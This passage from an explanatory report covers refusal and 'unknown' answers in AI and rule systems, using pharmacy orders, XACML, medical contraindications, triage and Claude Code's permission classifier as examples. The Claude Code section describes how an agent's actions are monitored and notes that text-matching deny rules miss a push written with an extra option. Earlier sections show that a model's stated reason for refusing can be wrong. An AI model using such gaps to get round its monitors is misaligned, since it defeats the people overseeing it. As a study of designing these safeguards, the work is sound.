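Itai and colleagues found much less overlap. Working mainly with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, they calculated one direction for ambiguous questions, one for missing knowledge and one for conflicts with human values. The cosine similarity was 0.19 between knowledge and values, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and values.

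These figures are compatible with Son and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.79 because the two teams measured different things. Son and colleagues reported the similarity at the layer where the two directions agreed most. Itai and colleagues took each direction from the layer where it most affected the model's replies, which was layer 19 for knowledge and layer 17 for values. They also used factual questions for knowledge and instructions for values, whereas Son and colleagues kept the topic and wording nearly constant across both types of prompt. Joad and colleagues, who used existing test prompts, typically found similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between their eleven kinds of refusal.

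In the other November study, *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) agree with Itai and colleagues that the two behaviours are distinct but not independent. A designer therefore can't assume that changing when a model says "I don't know" has no effect on when it says "I won't".

### Questions that have no answer

A model may say "I don't know" because it lacks the answer to a sensible question or because the question has no answer. Suppose a nurse asks the pharmacy's AI assistant what should replace a patient's evening dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, but the patient has never taken warfarin. More information about warfarin won't help. The assistant should point out the mistake, and someone should check whether the nurse has the wrong patient.

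In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in its answer shows that a question is unanswerable. Five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, each answered up to 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. Wagner measured confidence from the probabilities a model gave to the words it wrote, and trained a simple classifier on those figures. The classifier was fairly good at detecting wrong answers, ranking a right answer above a wrong one in 64% to 84% of random pairs, depending on the model. It was poor at detecting unanswerable questions, ranking an answerable question above an unanswerable one in only 54% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

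Probes on the models' internal activations ranked answerable and unanswerable questions correctly in 97% to 99% of pairs. Wagner also tested a program that looked only at which words each question contained, and it reached 87%. The unanswerable questions came from different sources and covered different subjects from the answerable ones, so much of the probes' success may come from recognising those subjects. The probes' scores therefore don't prove that the models internally register whether a question is answerable.

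A harder test used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. The classifier based on confidence scored 50% to 58% and the program that looked only at words scored 59%, while the probes still scored 69% to 73%. When asked directly whether a question was sound, the models scored at most 67%, so a follow-up question like "are you sure this makes sense?" is a weak safeguard.

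When instructed to look for false assumptions, Llama-3.1-8B, which had challenged none of them before, challenged 74% of the questions with a false assumption, but also 57% of the sound ones. In one reply, it denied that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. When Wagner used a probe to select the questions that came with the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. About a quarter of the questions on the forum rest on a false assumption. At that rate, 30% of the model's challenges would be justified if every question came with the instruction, and 50% if only those selected by the probe did. A nurse will probably still stop reading the corrections if half of them are baseless.

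Wagner also compared one threshold with two, requiring the system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and give at most half of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given. On Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold on confidence alone met both limits but let through only 5 of 16 right answers. Separate thresholds for answerability and confidence let through 12. Merging the two signals into one score let through 13, but the score did not show how much of the remaining risk came from unanswerable questions and how much from wrong answers. Sixteen cases are too few to choose between 12 and 13, so a designer who needs to distinguish these two sources of risk loses little by using separate thresholds.

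### How far to trust a stated reason

Many refusals give no reason, and people then disagree about what the reason was. Von Recum and colleagues asked four people to sort 501 refusals independently. At least three of the four agreed on a category in about 70% of cases, and in about 10% the group chose four or more different categories. The researchers had picked varied and unusual examples, so agreement on everyday refusals may be higher. But they attributed much of the disagreement to vague replies, which forced the annotators to guess the reason from the request. A prescriber who receives "I can't approve this order" has to guess the reason too.

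A model's stated reason for declining can also be wrong. Khindkar and Povarova altered the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B while it was declining requests to reveal its own instructions. Words about harm and danger in its replies rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The model still declined more than 80% of the time, but its explanation might now be that the information could hurt people. This shows that the explanation can change while the decision stays the same, but the experiment used ten prompts and an artificial change, so it does not show how often stated reasons are wrong in normal use.

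Even a marker trained into the model isn't fully reliable. In Jain and colleagues' test with separate markers, 988 replies began with a refusal marker, but 43 of them went on to answer, some after a disclaimer. Another 383 replies began with the marker for an answer, but 68 of them (18%) were refusals. A routing system that reads only the marker would record those 68 refusals as answers.

The pharmacy can test its own assistant with matched orders, much as Son and colleagues did with prompts. It takes an order that should go through and makes one copy without the kidney result and another from an unauthorised prescriber. The stated reason should change with the copy. Suppose the assistant declines every faulty copy and names the right fault 90% of the time, whichever fault it is. That sounds good enough to route on, but missing tests may be far more common than unauthorised prescribers. Out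 of 1,000 faulty orders, let 900 lack a test and 100 lack authority:

| Stated reason | Test really missing | Authority really missing | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A test is missing" | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| "The prescriber has no authority" | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Half of the prescribers the assistant calls unauthorised would be allowed to order the drug. Sending those orders to a colleague for a signature would waste the colleague's time and leave the missing test undone.

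The stated reason is still useful for deciding where to look first. If the assistant reports that the kidney result is missing, the pharmacy's software can check the patient's record, and if it reports that the prescriber has no authority, the software can check the staff list. When the lookup confirms the reason, the order can go straight to the laboratory or to an authorised colleague. When it doesn't, the order should go to a pharmacist with the assistant's explanation and the lookup result. The software should check the staff list even when the assistant raises no objection, because a fluent approval of order C does not authorise its prescriber.

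## Writing prohibitions and deciding which answer prevails

Two rules can give opposite answers about the same order, and a rule that depends on a missing fact may give no answer. Whoever writes the rules must decide in advance which answer prevails, who may lift a prohibition, and what the system does when nobody knows whether a prohibition applies. Doctors face the same problems with contraindications.

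### Absolute and relative contraindications

An absolute contraindication rules a treatment out however much the patient might benefit. A relative contraindication counts against the treatment, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The 2013 American guideline on severe heart attacks lists both kinds for drugs that dissolve blood clots. Any previous bleeding inside the skull is an absolute contraindication, and pregnancy is a relative one. The treating doctor may override a relative contraindication after weighing the risks, ideally with the patient, and should record the reason. Order A in the pharmacy, with its well-documented 30% risk, is an example of a relative contraindication.

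A rule that requires weighing risks against benefits needs someone available to weigh them. The World Health Organization sorts medical conditions into four categories for each method of contraception, from no restriction (1) to an unacceptable health risk (4). In category 3, the risks usually outweigh the benefits, but a clinician may still recommend the method if nothing else is suitable. Where clinical judgement is limited, the organisation advises treating category 3 like category 4. A relative contraindication then becomes an absolute one, although the evidence is the same. A routing system that runs overnight without a pharmacist is in a similar position to a clinic with limited clinical judgement.

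Some prohibitions also apply when facts are missing. The heart attack guideline lists a *suspected* tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, as an absolute contraindication to clot-dissolving drugs. The doctor doesn't have to confirm the tear before withholding the drug, and a scan that rules it out removes the prohibition. Similarly, the US safety programme for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, bars pharmacies from dispensing it to a patient who could become pregnant until a negative pregnancy test is on record. A missing test and a positive test both block the drug, but the patient can resolve a missing test by taking one.

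US regulations, by contrast, tell drug manufacturers to list only known hazards as contraindications and to leave out theoretical ones. If nobody has studied a drug in patients with impaired kidneys, its label may carry no contraindication for them. A pharmacy system that treats "no contraindication" as "safe for this patient" will then fill these patients' orders because the evidence is missing.

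### The pregnancy letters

For decades, American drug labels combined evidence and prohibition in a single letter. From 1979, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) graded most prescription drugs A, B, C, D or X for use in pregnancy. A and B went to drugs with reassuring studies. The other three grades worked as follows.

| Letter | Evidence | Use in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| C | Harm in animals and no adequate human studies, or no adequate studies in either | Allowed if the benefit justifies the risk |
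| D | Harm in humans | Allowed if the benefit justifies the risk |
| X | Harm in animals or humans | Contraindicated, because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit |

A doctor who saw a C could not tell whether the drug had harmed animal fetuses or whether nobody had looked. If it had harmed them, the doctor should weigh that warning sign. If nobody had looked, it may be sensible to choose an older drug with a longer record.

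The letter X caused a different problem because it depended on a drug's benefit as well as its risk. A drug that treated a dangerous disease could get a D, while a drug no more harmful to the fetus but with no worthwhile use in pregnancy got an X. Alphabetical order wrongly suggested that X drugs were always the most harmful.

The FDA abolished the letters in a rule it published in December 2014, which took effect in June 2015. It said the letters were confusing and too simple, and that people misread them as a scale of rising risk. Labels now carry a written summary instead. If the drug is contraindicated in pregnancy, the summary must say so first. It then describes the risks shown by human data, animal data and the drug's pharmacology, and names the source of each. Manufacturers must include the summary even when there are no data, and must disclose that there are none.

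The change has a drawback, because a busy doctor can read a letter faster than several paragraphs, and software can sort by it. A prescription checker can keep both advantages by storing two short codes, one for the evidence ("harm in animals", "no data") and one for the rule ("allowed", "weigh the benefit", "contraindicated"), and linking to the written summary.

### Four answers to a request for access

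Software that controls access to files and services has had separate codes for these cases for years. XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard for writing access rules. In version 3.0 of the standard, OASIS, the consortium that publishes it, divides the work between two programs. A decision program evaluates the rules, and an enforcement program guards the resource and acts on the decision. The decision program returns one of four answers:

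- Permit: the rules allow the request.
- Deny: the rules forbid it.
- NotApplicable: no rule covers it.
- Indeterminate: the program could not evaluate the rules, for example because a fact was missing, the network failed or a rule contained an error.

Suppose the pharmacy writes two rules. Rule 1 permits an order if an authorised prescriber has signed it. Rule 2 denies drug B if the patient's kidneys are impaired. When the kidney test is missing, rule 2 returns Indeterminate. Version 3.0 also records what the answer could have been. Rule 2 can only deny, so its result is "Indeterminate{D}". If the staff list is offline, rule 1 returns "Indeterminate{P}" because it could have returned Permit. A group of rules that could have returned either Permit or Deny returns "Indeterminate{DP}".

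The program must then combine the results. Under the deny-overrides method, it works down this list and stops at the first line that fits.

| Results from the rules | Combined answer |
|---|---|
| Any Deny | Deny |
| Any "could be either" | Could be either |
| "Could have been Deny", together with Permit or "could have been Permit" | Could be either |
| Any "could have been Deny" | Could have been Deny |
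| Any Permit | Permit |
| Any "could have been Permit" | Could have been Permit |
| Nothing applies | NotApplicable |

The third line covers order B. An authorised prescriber has signed it, so rule 1 gives Permit, while rule 2 could have been Deny. If the test shows impaired kidneys, rule 2 will override the Permit with a Deny; otherwise rule 2 won't apply and the Permit will stand. The combined answer is therefore "could be either".

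Sometimes a missing fact makes no difference. Suppose a third rule permits any order that a senior pharmacist has countersigned. If the staff list is offline but the countersignature is there, the rule that needs the list returns "could have been Permit" and the third rule returns Permit. The combined answer is Permit, since the staff list could only have added another Permit. Likewise, an order that breaks one rule is denied whatever the missing facts would have shown about the others.

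In the earlier case, the prescriber from order C writes order B and the kidney test is missing. Rule 1 doesn't apply because nobody with authority has signed, and rule 2 gives "could have been Deny", so the combined answer is the same. The pharmacy should still request the test, because a colleague may sign in the meantime, but it can tell from this answer that the test alone will not release the order.

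XACML then discards this information, because OASIS requires the final answer to be a plain Indeterminate, without the letters in brackets. The decision program may attach a code showing that facts are missing and list them, and the enforcement program may resend the request with those facts added. The second answer must not list any fact that the request already supplied, so the exchange has to end eventually. This is a good model for order B. The checker reports that a kidney result is missing, a nurse takes blood, and the order goes through the rules again. A pharmacy that builds its own checker should also keep the bracketed letters, because they show whether the missing fact could release the order.

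In a carelessly written program, the order of the rules can change the answer. Under the standard, a Deny wins wherever it appears. *XACML 3.0 Combining Algorithms* (Brossard, 2013) summarises the methods for other developers in a table where evaluation stops at the first Indeterminate, so a later Deny has no effect. In a pharmacy, stopping there could turn a forbidden order into a request for a blood test just because the kidney rule came first.

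A program that stops at the first Deny returns the correct answer but can waste time. If an order breaks one rule and lacks a test result that another rule needs, the pharmacist learns only about the broken rule. The missing test is discovered only after someone fixes the first problem and resubmits the order. The standard allows a program to evaluate every rule before it answers, and a pharmacy's program should do so.

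### How a missing fact can slip past a prohibition

In XACML, rule 2 may not report a missing kidney test, although everything above assumes that it does. Each reference to a fact has a setting called MustBePresent, which is "false" unless the rule's author changes it. When it is "false", a missing fact counts as an empty list of values. If rule 2 looks for "impaired" in an empty list, it finds no match and doesn't apply. Rule 1 still gives Permit, and the pharmacy fills order B even though the patient hasn't had a kidney test.

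OASIS warns about rules that work by exception, such as one that grants access to everyone except people who are a credit risk. If the credit record is unavailable, a person who should be refused may get in, and some people may be able to hide the record on purpose. For this reason, some authorities recommend avoiding such rules.

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services documents a similar problem. A company may want to deny any request from a user who has not signed in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The obvious rule, which denies requests in which the field for the second factor is "false", misses requests made with a long-term access key because they don't contain that field. Amazon's documentation recommends a version of the condition that also matches when the field is absent.

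The hospital can close the gap in the pharmacy in two ways. It can set MustBePresent to "true", so that a missing test produces an Indeterminate. Or it can replace the prohibition with a rule that permits drug B only if the record shows healthy kidneys. The second option is also safe, but it gives the same result for a missing test and an impaired kidney, because no rule permits the order in either case. The first is therefore better for a system that has to tell people what to do next.

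### Default and explicit denial

Order C is for another drug, so rule 2 doesn't apply. Nobody with authority has signed it, so rule 1 doesn't apply either. The combined answer is NotApplicable, which means that no rule forbids or allows the order.

The hospital has to choose what that answer means. OASIS strongly recommends treating it as a denial, although many web servers treat it as permission. Treating it as permission is risky because a rule can fail to match for trivial reasons. For instance, a web address can be written in several equivalent ways, and a rule that matches only one will not block the others. Similarly, a pharmacy rule that names a drug by its brand may miss the generic version.

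Amazon's documentation makes the same distinction for cloud permissions. With few exceptions, requests are denied by default, but an "allow" statement in a policy can override this implicit denial. An explicit denial comes from a "deny" statement and overrides every "allow". Many of Amazon's error messages show which kind of denial occurred. An administrator can fix an implicit denial by adding an "allow" statement, but this has no effect on an explicit denial, so the user has to find whoever controls the "deny" statement.

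The choice between them determines whether order C can ever go through. Suppose the hospital writes an explicit rule: "Deny any order whose prescriber lacks authority." If a colleague with authority then signs the order, rule 1 gives Permit, but the explicit Deny overrides it and the order is still refused. The hospital can avoid this by relying on the default denial, which any Permit lifts, or by writing the exception into the prohibition: "Deny any order whose prescriber lacks authority, unless an authorised colleague has signed it."

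A rule that other people should be able to lift, like a relative contraindication, belongs in the default or needs a written exception. Explicit denial suits prohibitions that no ordinary permission should override, such as a ban on a drug its manufacturer has recalled.

### When to erase the difference

XACML also offers a simpler method called deny-unless-permit, which returns Permit if any rule gives Permit and Deny in every other case. It never returns Indeterminate or NotApplicable, so a missing test, an offline staff list and a firm prohibition all result in the same Deny.

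Deny-unless-permit also lets one Permit override any number of Denies, which is not obvious from its name. If an authorised prescriber orders drug B for a patient with impaired kidneys, rule 1 gives Permit, rule 2 gives Deny, and the pharmacy fills the order. OASIS suggests using the method at the top of a set of rules, to guarantee a definite answer. The pharmacy can first combine its rules with deny-overrides, then apply deny-unless-permit to the single result. The order then goes through only if deny-overrides gave Permit.

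This is right for a device like the overnight dispensing cabinet, which has no use for a reason, and at a boundary where an explanation would help an attacker. Elsewhere, the pharmacy should log the inner answer before converting it.

An older version of deny-overrides lost the reason earlier, because it turned any Indeterminate into a Deny when it combined whole policies. It kept the two apart when it combined single rules. Version 3.0 retains the old method for compatibility but recommends the new one. In a 2024 draft of version 4.0, OASIS removed the old methods. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that extends the same model to formats other than XML, still uses the four answers.

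A hospital can block access by default and still distinguish unknown from forbidden. The standard describes a "deny-biased" enforcement program, which allows a request only on a Permit and blocks it on the other three answers. The decision program still returns Indeterminate when a fact is missing, so the enforcement program can fetch that fact and request a new decision while access stays blocked.

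### Permission rules for a coding agent

The coding agent Claude Code applies these ideas in a system where an AI model interprets some of the rules. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Anthropic explains that a more specific rule doesn't get priority. If a company denies all commands for Amazon's cloud, a narrower rule that allows one of them has no effect.

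In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews most actions that these rules don't settle, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation describes four tiers of rules for the classifier, which developers write in ordinary prose.

| Tier | Effect | What can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard denial | Blocks the action | Nothing the user asks for, and no exception |
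| Soft denial | Blocks the action | An exception or a specific request |
| Allow exception | Lifts a matching soft denial | – |
| Explicit user intent | Lifts any remaining soft denial | – |

The built-in hard denial covers sending private data out of the organisation. The soft denials include releasing software to customers and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history.

A request lifts a soft denial only if it is specific. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. According to Anthropic, even "you can force-push" is not enough, because the user has named the action but not the branch that makes it dangerous. An approval normally covers one action, and the classifier blocks the next one unless the user has granted standing permission. A hospital could similarly ask a doctor who overrides a relative contraindication to write "I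 accept the risk of bleeding with this dose for this patient", because "I accept the risk" is too broad to show what the doctor considered.

Individual developers can lift a company's soft denial by adding their own allow exceptions. Anthropic therefore advises companies to use an ordinary deny rule in centrally managed settings for anything that must never run. The program checks that rule before it consults the classifier, and no user can override it.

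Ordinary deny rules match the text of a command, so a rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses the same operation when an extra option separates the two words. The classifier can recognise the operation in either form, but it is an AI model and may misjudge a case. A company that needs certainty has to limit what the program can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts its access to files and the network.

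Users can also state a prohibition in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier then blocks pushes until the user withdraws the instruction, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it has passed. But the classifier rereads the instruction in the conversation every time, and the program doesn't store it as a rule, so the prohibition can vanish if the program shortens a long conversation and drops that message. The pharmacy would run the same risk if it kept "do not give drug E" only in a free-text note.

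### When the check returns no verdict

When the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code usually blocks the action, as it would after a denial, but shows a different message. The user sees that the action did not run because the check had no usable answer. After a denial, the user instead sees that the classifier denied the action, along with the matching rule, such as "Production Deploy".

The remedies differ too. After a real denial, according to Anthropic, the user can add a destination to the list of trusted ones, write an allow rule for a command that should always run, or state the intention explicitly and let the agent try again. None of these helps when the classifier is out of order. The remedies for that depend on the cause and are given in Anthropic's list of error messages.

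| Why there is no verdict | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded or timed out | The action does not run | Try again after a few seconds |
| A separate safety filter refused the classifier's request because of earlier text in the conversation | The action does not run | Approve the action by hand in another mode, or start a new conversation |
| The conversation is too long for the program's own classifier request, and the program can't shorten it | In an interactive session, the program asks the user | Answer the prompt, or shorten the conversation |

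Retrying fixes the first problem but not the second, because the same text will trigger the filter again. A single "no verdict" label would therefore still be too coarse. In the second case, Claude Code also tells the agent that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should continue with other tasks. Without that information, an agent might abandon an acceptable plan.

The distinction also affects how Claude Code counts blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Many blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, so it makes sense to bring in a person. A refusal by the separate safety filter doesn't indicate this, and Claude Code doesn't count it. Until version 2.1.225, it counted these refusals and gave the agent the same message as for a real denial.

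Even a real denial can come from a lack of information. By default, the classifier treats only the agent's working folder and the online copies of that project as trusted. It treats every other destination as external until somebody lists it. A company's own server can therefore trigger the rule against leaking data because nobody has listed it as the company's. This default denial looks like an explicit one, and adding the server to the list fixes it.

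### Choosing what happens when the answer is missing

If the answer is missing, a system can proceed, stop, or ask someone. The choice should depend on how easily people can undo the action and how much harm a delay would do.

| | Delay does little harm | Delay does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Ask, or wait for the fact | Proceed, and check afterwards |
| Hard to undo | Stop until the fact arrives | Ask someone with authority at once, and look for a smaller step that people can undo |

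Claude Code's classifier uses different defaults for different missing facts. It blocks a command that would delete a folder whose name it can't work out. A deletion may be permanent, while a block causes a short delay because the agent can write out the full name and try again. If the classifier can't tell whether a project is public or private, it doesn't block a push for that reason alone and relies on its other rules about what the push contains.

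Stopping isn't always the cautious choice. Strom and colleagues ended a trial of a drug alert that doctors could barely override because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. Asking isn't always cautious either, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than asking users for approval. Asking also requires someone who can answer. When Claude Code runs unattended and the conversation is too long to check, nobody can answer, so the program skips the action and carries on.

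For order B, we can compare the options with the costs used earlier. Filling the order without a test has an expected cost of 30. Testing first costs 5.44 on average, plus whatever harm the delay does. Waiting is therefore better than filling the order as long as the delay costs less than

30 − 5.44 = 24.56.

For a routine prescription, an hour's wait costs almost nothing, so the default should be to hold the order and request the test. In an emergency, the delay might cost 40. Filling the order would then be cheaper than waiting, but there may be a better option. Drug B is dangerous mainly because it builds up in the body, so suppose that one dose carries a tenth of the expected harm, or 3. The hospital can give one dose immediately and hold the rest until the result arrives, at a cost of

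3 + 5.44 = 8.44.

This is better than waiting whenever the loss from the delay is greater than 3. The pharmacy can't take back the single dose, but it can still cancel the rest of the order.

If the hospital bars drug B for patients with impaired kidneys, the rule itself should cover patients whose kidney function has not been measured. It might read: "Do not give drug B to a patient with impaired kidneys. If nobody has measured kidney function, hold the order and request the test. In an emergency, a senior doctor may authorise one dose." Without the last two sentences, the programmer who sets MustBePresent decides what happens to these patients.

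Order C is missing nothing, but it still needs an authorised colleague's signature. A costly delay is a reason to phone the colleague instead of leaving the order in a queue.

If the staff list is offline, the pharmacy cannot check whether the prescriber has authority. Waiting for the list to come back might take minutes or all night. A countersignature is usually faster, and it settles the matter whatever the list would have shown, so the default should be the same phone call. The log should still record "staff list unavailable" rather than "no authority", so that nobody reprimands a prescriber who may have done nothing wrong.

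## Triage categories and the workload of human reviewers

Hospital staff who hold order B for a blood test and phone a colleague about order C still have to decide which to deal with first and find time for both. Emergency departments have this problem all day and handle it with triage, which means sorting patients by how soon they need care when staff can't treat everyone at once.

### Sorting by urgency

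According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index. A nurse assigns each patient one of its five levels by working through four questions.

1. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the patient likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
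3. How many kinds of resources, such as laboratory tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? Several means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.
4. Does a patient at level 3, 4 or 5 have a dangerous pulse, breathing rate or oxygen level? If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

A patient can need urgent care whether or not anyone knows what is wrong. Chest pain that might be a heart attack puts a patient at level 2 before any test has confirmed the cause. Someone who only wants a prescription refilled is level 5, however well staff understand the case.

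To answer the third question, the nurse counts what the patient will need, regardless of what the department has free. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to choose a level that fits the available beds, and it removed wording that encouraged this from the 2023 edition. It also says it is dangerous for colleagues to press a nurse to lower a patient's level because the department is full. A level 2 patient who has to wait because the waiting room is full remains level 2. A nurse may change the level if the patient's condition changes before a doctor's examination, and must then record what changed and why.

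### "Not now, given what we have"

After a bombing or a train crash, the available resources do affect a patient's category. *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008) presents SALT, a scheme that an American expert committee proposed as a national standard. Rescuers first tell everyone who can walk to go to a certain place, and ask the others to wave. They assess people who lie still or are bleeding heavily first, then those who waved, and finally those who walked. After quick lifesaving steps, such as stopping heavy bleeding, they put each person in one of five categories.

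The *SALT Triage* flowchart has four checks for anyone who is breathing: the person follows commands or moves purposefully, has a pulse in the limbs, breathes without distress, and has no uncontrolled heavy bleeding.

| Category | Colour | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Red | Fails a check, but is likely to survive given current resources |
| Expectant | Grey | Fails a check, and is unlikely to survive given current resources |
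| Delayed | Yellow | Passes every check, but has more than minor injuries |
| Minimal | Green | Passes every check and has only minor injuries |
| Dead | Black | Is not breathing |

Only the words "given current resources" distinguish red from grey. The committee points out that 30 casualties with four ambulances are a different problem from 30 casualties with sixteen. Under the same rules, a person with the same severe injuries might be grey in the first case and red in the second.

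"Expectant" means "not now, given what we have". It differs from "unknown" because the rescuer may understand the injuries perfectly well, and from "forbidden" because treatment can start without anyone's permission. The committee wants rescuers to be able to find these patients easily, reassess them often as help arrives, and change their category when appropriate.

That meaning is easy to lose in practice. Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised* quotes a practitioner who says that a grey tag means "there's not any hope" and that rescuers should concentrate on others. A rescuer who understands the tag that way has little reason to return when more ambulances arrive.

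There is little evidence that triage schemes sort people well. The committee found no scheme that researchers had properly validated for mass casualties. A retrospective study of an older scheme's use after a 2002 train crash found that rescuers had put 64 of 132 patients in the right category and 65 in one that was too urgent. When too many people get high priority, the most urgent patients have to compete with less urgent ones for care.

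Urgency is a third label, separate from "unknown" and "forbidden". It determines how quickly a held order needs attention, while the reason for the hold determines what has to happen and who can do it. Suppose one patient needs drug B tonight and another needs it next week, and both lack a kidney test. Both orders are unknown and need the same test, but the laboratory should do tonight's first. An urgent version of order C needs the same signature as a routine one, only sooner.

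The pharmacy should also record when an order is waiting only because no pharmacist is free. Logging the order as "unknown" may lead someone to order an unnecessary test, and logging it as "forbidden" may lead the prescriber to give up on the drug. The pharmacy should remove the "waiting for a pharmacist" status as soon as one becomes available, just as a grey tag should change when an ambulance arrives.

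### One day, 1,000 orders

How long orders wait depends on how much work the system sends to people. Suppose the pharmacy's AI checks 1,000 orders in a day. It clears 770, flags 125 as harmful and marks 105 as unknown. All the prescribers are authorised, so none of the orders needs a colleague's signature.

If the 230 held orders go into one queue and a pharmacist spends 6 minutes on each, the reviews take

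230 × 6 = 1,380 minutes, or 23 hours.

Now suppose the system records why it held each order. Of the 105 unknown orders, 75 lack a record, such as a kidney result or the patient's weight, and a pharmacist can send each one back in 1 minute with a request for the missing item. Of the 125 flagged orders, 85 break an absolute rule, such as a ban on giving patients a drug to which they are severely allergic. Pharmacists may not override such a rule, so these orders return to the prescriber without review. The remaining 70 orders still take 6 minutes each.

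| Held orders | Number | Hours in one queue | Hours with separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, record missing | 75 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| Unknown for another reason | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Flagged, absolute rule | 85 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Flagged, needs judgement | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 230 | 23 | 8.25 |

Separate routes save 14.75 hours a day, and 8.5 of those hours come from the absolute rules. Prescribers still have to choose another drug for those 85 patients, but they would have had to do that after a pharmacist's review too.

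If nobody in the pharmacy looks at the 85 orders, a badly written rule could block safe prescriptions for weeks. A single rule can affect thousands of prescriptions, as the nasal spray rule in Shanghai did. A pharmacist could review ten of the 85 at random each day, which would take an hour. If a faulty rule caused a tenth of the blocks, the first day's sample would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them.

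Requesting missing records saves less time if the orders come back and still need a review. Each request takes one minute and each review it prevents saves six, so the requests save time overall if more than one in six settles the order. A request for order B will almost certainly settle it, because either kidney result moves the risk out of the range that needs a pharmacist. Requests for a missing weight may settle orders less often.

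The comparison changes if the old system had no "unknown" category and simply guessed on those 105 orders, filling some and blocking others without involving a pharmacist. Pharmacists then had only the 125 flagged orders to review, which took 12.5 hours. Referring all 105 unknown orders to them adds

105 × 6 = 630 minutes, or 10.5 hours.

If a hospital adds an "unknown" category and sends every order in it to a pharmacist, its pharmacists' work will nearly double. If it instead sends the 75 incomplete orders back for the missing records, the 105 orders add only 4.25 hours of work. Whether the benefit is worth the extra time depends on how many of the old guesses were wrong.

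### Unreadable eye photographs

Programmes that screen people with diabetes for eye disease have had to deal with large numbers of unknowns. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used an AI system to read retinal photographs. They found that clinics with limited resources had trouble producing photographs that met the system's thresholds for image quality.

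*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported on patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The AI detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and had about the same specificity. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for diabetic eye disease, ungradable images or low vision.

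That total combines people who may need treatment to save their sight with people who may only need a better photograph. A hospital planning its eye clinic would want separate numbers, because a technician can retake a photograph but can't treat a damaged retina. The specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the AI did not save them that work during the study.

Two Indian studies from 2025 found opposite problems with the "ungradable" label. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with specialist graders on 4,537 photographs, one per patient. The AI called 947 (20.9%) ungradable for retinopathy, and the graders called 596 (13.1%) ungradable. The graders could therefore read at least 351 of the photographs the AI rejected.

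Clinic staff took up to three photographs of each eye and, if none was usable, gave the patient drops to widen the pupil and tried again. They referred patients who still had an ungradable eye to a specialist. The AI rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest clouding inside the eye and pupils that do not widen fully as possible causes. A clinic with many older patients should expect a higher rate of unknowns than the overall figure.

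The rejection rate was high partly because the developers set a strict threshold for image quality to make the diagnoses more accurate. Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle adjust this threshold. Loosening it would send fewer patients to specialists, but the AI would also have to assess lower-quality photographs.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested a different AI at a community health centre in Punjab. The AI accepted all but 4 of 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 of them ungradable, including 21 with cataract, a clouding of the lens that can hide the retina from the camera. The AI accepted all 21. Like the Danish screening program that never reported grey, it reported few unknowns because it gave results for images that people could not read.

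For a patient with cataract, "ungradable" is useful information, because another photograph will probably fail too and the patient may need an eye surgeon whatever the state of the retina. An AI that accepts the image omits this information and may report a result that the photograph can't support.

Images are sometimes ungradable because of conditions in the building where they are taken. Duggal and colleagues report that poorly controlled lighting and power problems had made 26% of images ungradable. After improvements that included a dark room and sturdier equipment, 95.6% were gradable. Changing the AI's threshold could not have achieved this without lowering its standards, and staff in a programme that recorded only "referred" would not have known to check the lighting.

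Of the 64 patients referred in Punjab, only nine followed the advice to see an eye doctor, and the most common reason for not going was the harvest. A programme that counts all 64 referrals as resolved will overestimate how many people it has helped.

### When work arrives faster than people can do it

Reviewers can keep up only if the number of cases multiplied by the time each one takes stays within the time available. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes the condition as

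V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review, L the time a proper review takes, and C the reviewers' total time. If the condition fails, some cases go unreviewed or each gets less attention, and either way reviewers catch fewer errors.

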